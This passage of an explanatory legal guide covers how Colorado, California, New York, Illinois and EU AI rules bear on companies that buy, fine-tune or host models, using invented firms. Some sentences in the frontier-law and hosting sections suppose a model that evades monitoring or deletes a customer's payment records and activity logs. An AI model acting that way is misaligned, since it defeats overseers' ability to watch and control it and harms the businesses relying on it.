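The exemption doesn't cover hiring. If Larkfield used Alder 2 to rank applicants for adjuster jobs in Colorado, it would have to follow these steps:

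1. Before using the tool in the decision, tell applicants about it in a clear and conspicuous notice.
2. If it rejects an applicant, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days, and explain how to ask for more information, including the model's name and version number.
3. On request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the model.

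Larkfield would have to offer the human review only if it was commercially reasonable. The rules that the state adopted on November 19 require a company that refuses a review on this ground to support its decision with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The October draft gave companies 15 days to answer a request for more information and 45 days to complete a review. The act also requires companies to keep records for three years.

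Colorado's law can also give a buyer information that SB 53 doesn't. A developer must give companies that deploy its technology a description of the technology's known limitations, known harmful uses and categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring it. It must also notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. It can put the details in public release notes if it tells each company directly that it has posted them.

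These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold, licensed or contracted for the technology to influence this kind of decision. A developer that sells a general-purpose model can avoid them by not offering it for hiring. Larkfield could ask Alder to name hiring as a permitted use in their contract, which would help bring Alder within the law, but Alder might refuse for that reason. If Larkfield instead bought a hiring product that a software company had built on Alder 2, the software company would have to supply the documents.

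The contract matters in discrimination lawsuits too. Under Colorado's act, courts must allocate fault between the developer and the company using the technology. The developer is liable under these provisions only to the extent that the customer used the technology as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract clauses that shift one party's liability for its own violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws to the other. Larkfield couldn't make Alder pay for Larkfield's discrimination, and Alder couldn't make Larkfield pay for Alder's, though either could buy insurance.

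Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure rules and consumer rights. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. A federal court order has delayed enforcement further. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has until 28 days after the final rules are adopted, which would be December 17, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The order has not changed the act's effective date, so companies should still prepare for January 1.

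### What insurance regulators expect

The Colorado Division of Insurance has its own rules for algorithms. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* explains that in October 2025 the division extended a regulation for life insurers to car insurers and health plans, which had to comply and file their first report by July 1, 2026.

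According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), insurers must document several things that a buyer of AI would want to track anyway: an inventory of models with version numbers and explanations of material changes, tests for unfair discrimination, and monitoring for drift (a change in a model's performance over time). They must also describe how they choose outside vendors.

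This regulation covers outside consumer data, such as credit records, and the algorithms and predictive models that use it. If Alder 2 reads only Larkfield's policies, photographs and repair estimates, the regulation may not apply to the claims tool. The regulation also doesn't cover home insurance. So Larkfield could be exempt from Colorado's general AI law because insurers have their own statute, even though the detailed rules under that statute don't cover this tool. Ordinary insurance law and the statute's ban on unfair discrimination would still limit how the company treats claimants.

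Regulators elsewhere rely more on general expectations. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, published a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and more than 20 states, including Illinois, have adopted it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to investigate AI vendors before buying and, where appropriate, to negotiate audit rights and a promise that the vendor will cooperate with regulators. A regulator may ask Larkfield to explain why it chose Alder and how it supervises the AI model.

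Alder's published documents could be part of the answer, especially if Larkfield saved them with notes on its questions and Alder's replies. But they would not show that the claims tool treats people fairly, and a regulator would expect Larkfield's own test results for that.

### California's labels for AI images, video and audio

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) can affect a buyer through its license. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) covers companies that make generative AI systems that have more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. Since August 2, 2026, these companies have had to put a hidden label in images, video and audio their systems generate, according to the National Law Review. A free detection tool lets people check for AI-generated content.

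If such a company licenses its system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the label. Under the rule reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a company that learns a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the label must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

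Larkfield's claim summaries are text, so the labeling rule doesn't affect them. But suppose Larkfield also used Alder's system to produce spoken explanations of settlements, and an engineer disabled the labels to make the files smaller. If Alder were covered by SB 942, it would have four days to end the license, and Larkfield could lose the claims tool too if that license covered both products. Orrick's *Navigating the California AI Transparency Act* (2025) adds that a licensee that keeps using the system after the license ends could be sued for a court order and attorney's fees.

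The National Law Review says a company can lose its license for failing to include the required labels. The statutory text that Orrick reproduces is narrower and concerns changes to the system's capability, so a company would probably not lose its license because its email software accidentally removed a label from a finished file. Larkfield should still make it hard for staff to switch the labels off, and ask for separate licenses for separate products.

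### What a European buyer would get

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give their business customers documentation that helps them understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. The documentation includes acceptable uses, how to integrate the model with other software, the formats and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice also agreed to answer requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

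Larkfield sells insurance only in the United States, so it can't demand the European documentation. But if Alder sells its model in Europe, it has already written these documents and could easily send a copy. They are therefore one of the better things for Larkfield to ask for first.

The documentation would help most with technical planning. It would not include the model's error rate on Larkfield's claims or the results of a bias test on its customers. The EU also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators rather than to their customers, so a European insurer would also need an incident clause in its contract.

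### How much the frontier laws help a buyer

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the trade publication CIO Dive wrote that the law would have implications for businesses relying on some of the top AI providers. A skeptical purchasing manager could reply that it changes very little. Leading developers published long reports on their models before the law required them, and those reports mostly cover disasters that an insurer like Larkfield will never cause. Larkfield's most likely problems are wrong refusals, biased recommendations and leaked files, which it has to manage through its own tests and contracts.

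The skeptic is right about day-to-day claims work, but the laws have changed the legal status of the documents. A large developer that once described its safeguards voluntarily now risks a penalty if the description is materially false, and it can't quietly stop publishing. Buyers therefore have somewhat better evidence than a sales presentation. A small buyer can also ask precise questions, such as why a security commitment has disappeared, without first negotiating for the document that contained it.

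A developer's published statements may also help a buyer after something goes wrong. Suppose Alder wrote that an outside lab had tested whether its model deletes activity logs, but the lab had not, and the model then deleted Larkfield's payment records. The insurer could use the false statement to support a misrepresentation claim under general law. Business contracts often include a clause saying that the buyer relied on nothing outside the contract, which could weaken such a claim. This is another reason to have Alder confirm its published statements in the contract.

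The same documents can hurt the buyer. If Alder's transparency report warns against using the model to refuse insurance claims without human review, a policyholder whose claim Larkfield refused automatically could use that warning against Larkfield. Alder could also cite it to argue that Larkfield had misused the model. Once developers publish such restrictions, buyers will find it harder to argue that they didn't know.

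The frontier documents become more useful as a company gives a model more freedom. While Alder 2 only recommends what an adjuster should do, Larkfield's own accuracy test should matter far more than those documents in choosing a supplier. If Larkfield later lets the model approve payments and change customer records, evidence that a model evades monitoring could be a good reason to reject it, even if it scores slightly better on claims.

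## A company that fine-tunes, hosts or trains a model

The insurer Larkfield used Alder 2 without modifying it. A company that trains a model further, or builds one, may become a frontier developer with its own duties. The state laws leave some doubt about when that happens, because they don't clearly specify whose computing counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Four more invented companies help to locate the line:

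- Fenwood Bank fine-tunes Alder 2 (trains it further on the bank's own examples) through a service that Alder runs. The bank uploads 50 million tokens of past customer conversations, and Alder's computers do the training. The result answers customers' questions on the bank's website.
- Pinnock Freight downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. It fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of shipping records and uses it only in its own offices.
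- Briefwell, a software company, fine-tunes a larger open-weight model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents and sells access to law firms.
- Sorrel Labs trains its own model from the start.

### How much computing each company uses

The rule of thumb for training compute, six times the active parameters times the tokens, also works for fine-tuning. Pinnock's model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold. On chips that average 5 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $270. Going through the records three times would triple both the compute and the cost.

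Fenwood can't calculate its figure exactly because Alder doesn't publish the number of parameters. The table assumes that Alder 2 uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Fenwood can find an upper limit by assuming 10 trillion instead, and the job would still take only 3 × 10^21 operations.

Training the original models took far more computation. Alder used 2 × 10^26 operations. The maker of Pinnock's model trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Briefwell's model has 300 billion active parameters and was trained on 67 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Sorrel's first training run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adds 2 × 10^25.

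| Company | Its own operations | Total, including the original model | Frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Frontier developer if the total counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwood Bank | 6 × 10^19 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Pinnock Freight | 2.4 × 10^20 | About 8.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Briefwell | 1.8 × 10^22 | About 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Sorrel Labs | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

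Sorrel can't avoid the laws by calling its reinforcement learning a separate project, because the laws count a developer's later training together with the first run. Pinnock stays under the threshold of 10^26 operations whether or not the runs are counted together, because a model with 40 billion active parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach it.

### Whose computing counts

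The result for Fenwood and Briefwell depends on two definitions in SB 53. In the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in "the original training run" as well as in later modifications. Briefwell's product is therefore a frontier model, although Briefwell did only about 0.015 percent of the training. To be a frontier developer, the person who trained the model must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

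On one reading, Briefwell meets that condition because it trained a model whose total training compute, counted as the act directs, exceeds 10^26 operations. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to require this combined count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes the count as cumulative.

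On the other reading, which seems better, a company has to use that much computing itself. If anyone who trained a frontier model automatically met the condition, the words about what "the person has used" would add almost nothing, and courts try not to treat words in a statute as useless. The Legislature also told the Department of Technology to aim for a definition that covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

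Under the combined count, if Fenwood had $2 billion in revenue, the bank would become a large frontier developer just by uploading a file of old conversations. It would have to publish a framework, register in New York, pay part of that state's oversight costs and, from 2028, hire an auditor under Illinois law, even though it has never held the model's weights. Fenwood could argue that Alder did the training, but the definition also covers a person who "initiated" it.

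If only a company's own computing counts, a frontier model can exist without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report an incident. Curl has a similar concern about application developers such as Cursor and Harvey, which could offer abilities near the frontier by fine-tuning open-weight models.

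In the Airbnb example, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen could make Airbnb a frontier developer only if the compute for the original training and the fine-tuning together exceeded the threshold. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, but Alibaba has published enough about some versions for a rough estimate. The largest open-weight model in the original Qwen3 release uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the threshold, so ordinary fine-tuning of that version would not make Airbnb a frontier developer on either reading. Newer and larger models may be closer to the threshold.

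Curl proposes using the combined count but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb and Fenwood, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply. Under the vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Briefwell would fall far below both thresholds. The European test would also cover the company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^25.

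If a company distilled Alder 2 by training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of its answers, it would use about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The new model might have many of Alder 2's abilities, but SB 53 does not clearly count the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train Alder 2 toward the new model's total. Curl suggests that the state may need to count them. That would be hard to enforce, since developers often train on web text, which already contains a lot of AI output, and they may not know which model wrote it.

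### New York, Illinois and the question of guidance

New York copied California's definition of a frontier developer, so it has the same ambiguity. The Illinois General Assembly left out the words about what the person "has used, or intends to use". Its act covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. That wording makes the combined count slightly easier to argue for, although a company could still argue that the computing power it used did not meet the threshold.

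Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, would have added two rules for when an unaffiliated person modifies a frontier model. The original developer would not count as the frontier developer of the new version, and the person who modified it would count if they met the definition for that version. The second rule would not have settled when modifying a model makes someone a frontier developer, because it relied on the same definition. The signed act contains neither rule, and a court could infer either that legislators rejected the rules or that they thought them unnecessary.

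The first rule would have answered the objection in *More on SB 53* that California's bill appeared to make original developers responsible for other people's modifications. Under the final text, developers of open-weight models are unlikely to have that responsibility. The maker of Briefwell's original model does not deploy Briefwell's version, so it does not have to publish a transparency report for it. Alder has more reason to be careful, because it runs Fenwood's version on its own computers and makes it available to the bank. It can reduce the uncertainty by explaining in its framework when a customer's fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

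California's Department of Technology could address fine-tuning in its first recommendations to the legislature. New York's DIGIT office could explain how it interprets the law on fine-tuning, and its public list of large frontier developers may show whether any company that only fine-tunes models has registered.

A company in Fenwood's position can protect itself with little effort by keeping a one-page record for each model it fine-tunes. The record should list the original model, its training compute (if known), the number of tokens the company used for fine-tuning, the number of passes through them, and the resulting compute estimate.

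### Affiliates and the revenue test

The affiliates whose revenue counts toward the $500 million test include companies the developer controls, companies that control it, and companies with the same controlling owner.

If a supermarket chain with $3 billion in revenue owns 80 percent of Sorrel, the lab is a large frontier developer even if its own revenue is $40 million. A cloud company with a 15 percent stake and no power to direct Sorrel would probably not be an affiliate. A 40 percent stake with several board seats would be harder to classify because SB 53 does not define control.

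The test uses gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so losses make no difference. If Sorrel's own revenue first passes $500 million in 2027, its heavier duties begin in January 2028. A takeover could bring them sooner. If the supermarket chain bought Sorrel in June, the text seems to require combining their revenue from the previous year immediately. The only grace period in the definitions and audit rules is the 90 days Illinois allows before a new large developer must hire an auditor.

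The laws require companies to count their affiliates' revenue but not their affiliates' computing. One subsidiary could therefore train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another could add 4 × 10^25, and their corporate group might argue that neither is a frontier developer. This would be risky in New York and Illinois, because their laws define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define a person, but a California court might still treat the two subsidiaries as one developer.

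The revenue test also determines how much the uncertainty about fine-tuning matters. If the combined count applied, Briefwell, with revenue of $30 million, would have only the lighter duties and face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring them, while Fenwood could face the act's full penalties.

### California's law on training data

Briefwell and Fenwood probably have no duties under SB 53, but both probably have some under AB 2013, a California law that requires public summaries of training data. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, and has no compute or revenue threshold.

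*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024, reproduced in AGORA) defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes what a generative AI system does or how well it does it, including through fine-tuning. This can include fine-tuning another company's model, according to the law firm Foley's guide *I Build Generative AI Technology*.

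Briefwell sells its system to any law firm that wants it, so it should post a summary. Fenwood should too if fine-tuning materially changed how its website assistant performs. Pinnock doesn't have to, because only its own staff use its model. Sorrel must post a summary if it offers its model, or a product built on it, to the public. The law covers systems released on or after January 1, 2022, whether or not users pay. Developers must update the documentation before each new release or substantial modification.

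The summary has to cover at least twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
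- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data.

It is unclear how much of this Briefwell must provide about the model it started from. The law requires documentation of data "used by the developer" for training, which suggests that Briefwell needs to describe only its own legal documents. But the summary must cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the original maker's data. The narrower reading is more practical, since Briefwell can't describe data it has never seen. Briefwell could also link to the original maker's summary, if there is one.

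AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and national security or defense systems that only federal bodies can use. It has no exemption for trade secrets, which Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* calls unusual. SB 53, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets.

AB 2013 doesn't specify a penalty or who enforces it. California's attorney general can probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the basis for the state's suit against OpenAI.

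### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, arguing that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The bill's author, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, had a different purpose in mind, which was to help consumers compare AI systems.

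The trade secret argument is stronger for some items than others. A list of the companies that sold data to xAI could be useful to a rival, but a statement that the data includes copyrighted works would reveal very little. The law also accepts high-level summaries and approximate numbers.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the ruling denied emergency relief and did not find the law constitutional.

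xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech organization describes the brief it filed in July, which argued that the public needs more information about generative AI systems. At a hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

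The Institute for Law & AI thinks the court's choice of legal test could affect other AI transparency laws. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, such as the number of items in a dataset. They are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion, and a developer could argue that its frontier AI framework is an opinion. A win for California would therefore help the state defend SB 53 but would not guarantee that it survives a similar challenge.

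### Do summaries of training data help anyone?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) support transparency but argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws such as AB 2013 often require information that doesn't serve the laws' goals. One of the paper's ten co-authors, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

For example, a person who wants to know whether Briefwell trained its model on their divorce records will learn only that the data includes personal information. To answer the question, Briefwell would have to let people search its training data for a particular document. Shen and colleagues classify this as access to data, a higher level of transparency than the descriptions AB 2013 requires.

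Their second concern is enforcement, because outsiders can rarely check a summary by questioning the model. A model can memorize a document without ever repeating it, and text it does repeat may have come from any of several sources. The first sign of a false summary may be a complaint from a data supplier or a worker who labeled the data.

They also doubt that disclosure alone changes what companies do or what the public understands. Research on other disclosure laws has found that they produce large amounts of information that most people don't consider useful. Irwin's hope that consumers will compare systems seems optimistic if nearly every large developer reports that its data includes both copyrighted works and personal information.

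The summaries may be more useful to professional buyers. If Briefwell's page shows that it collected its legal documents between 2015 and 2023, a law firm knows to check the system's answers against newer cases. The benefit is modest, but describing the data takes Briefwell little work, because a company that fine-tunes a model has usually chosen its own data. A developer that collected trillions of tokens years ago will find it much harder to reconstruct the details.

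### Hosting a model whose maker publishes no framework

A company that only hosts an open-weight model isn't a developer under the frontier laws, even if it rents out access to it, because it hasn't trained a model. But it may know much less about the model than Alder's customers know about Alder 2.

The maker of Pinnock's model has no duty to publish a framework, because the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the maker doesn't publish safety information voluntarily either, Pinnock has no test results showing whether the model evades monitoring, no description of outside evaluations and no safety promises to compare from one year to the next. If the maker has never trained a frontier model, it is also exempt from reporting incidents to California and from SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that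 models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Pinnock also has less help if something goes wrong. Alder can watch for misuse of Alder 2, improve its filters and withdraw a faulty version, but only Pinnock can do this for the copy on its own servers. If researchers discover a way around the model's safeguards, Pinnock has to find out and respond itself. Its fine-tuning may also have weakened those safeguards, which can happen even when the training data is harmless. Because Pinnock downloaded the model under a standard license, it probably has no contract in which to ask for incident notices.

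In return, Pinnock's shipping records stay on its own machines, and nobody else can change or retire its copy of the model, so it can keep testing the exact version it uses. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a tool that drafts delivery schedules for a person to check. If Pinnock wanted the model to book trucks and pay drivers by itself, it would first need to test for the hacking and evasion that a large frontier developer has to assess. Few freight companies have staff who can do that, so Pinnock might do better to pay an outside tester or choose an open-weight model whose maker publishes its results.
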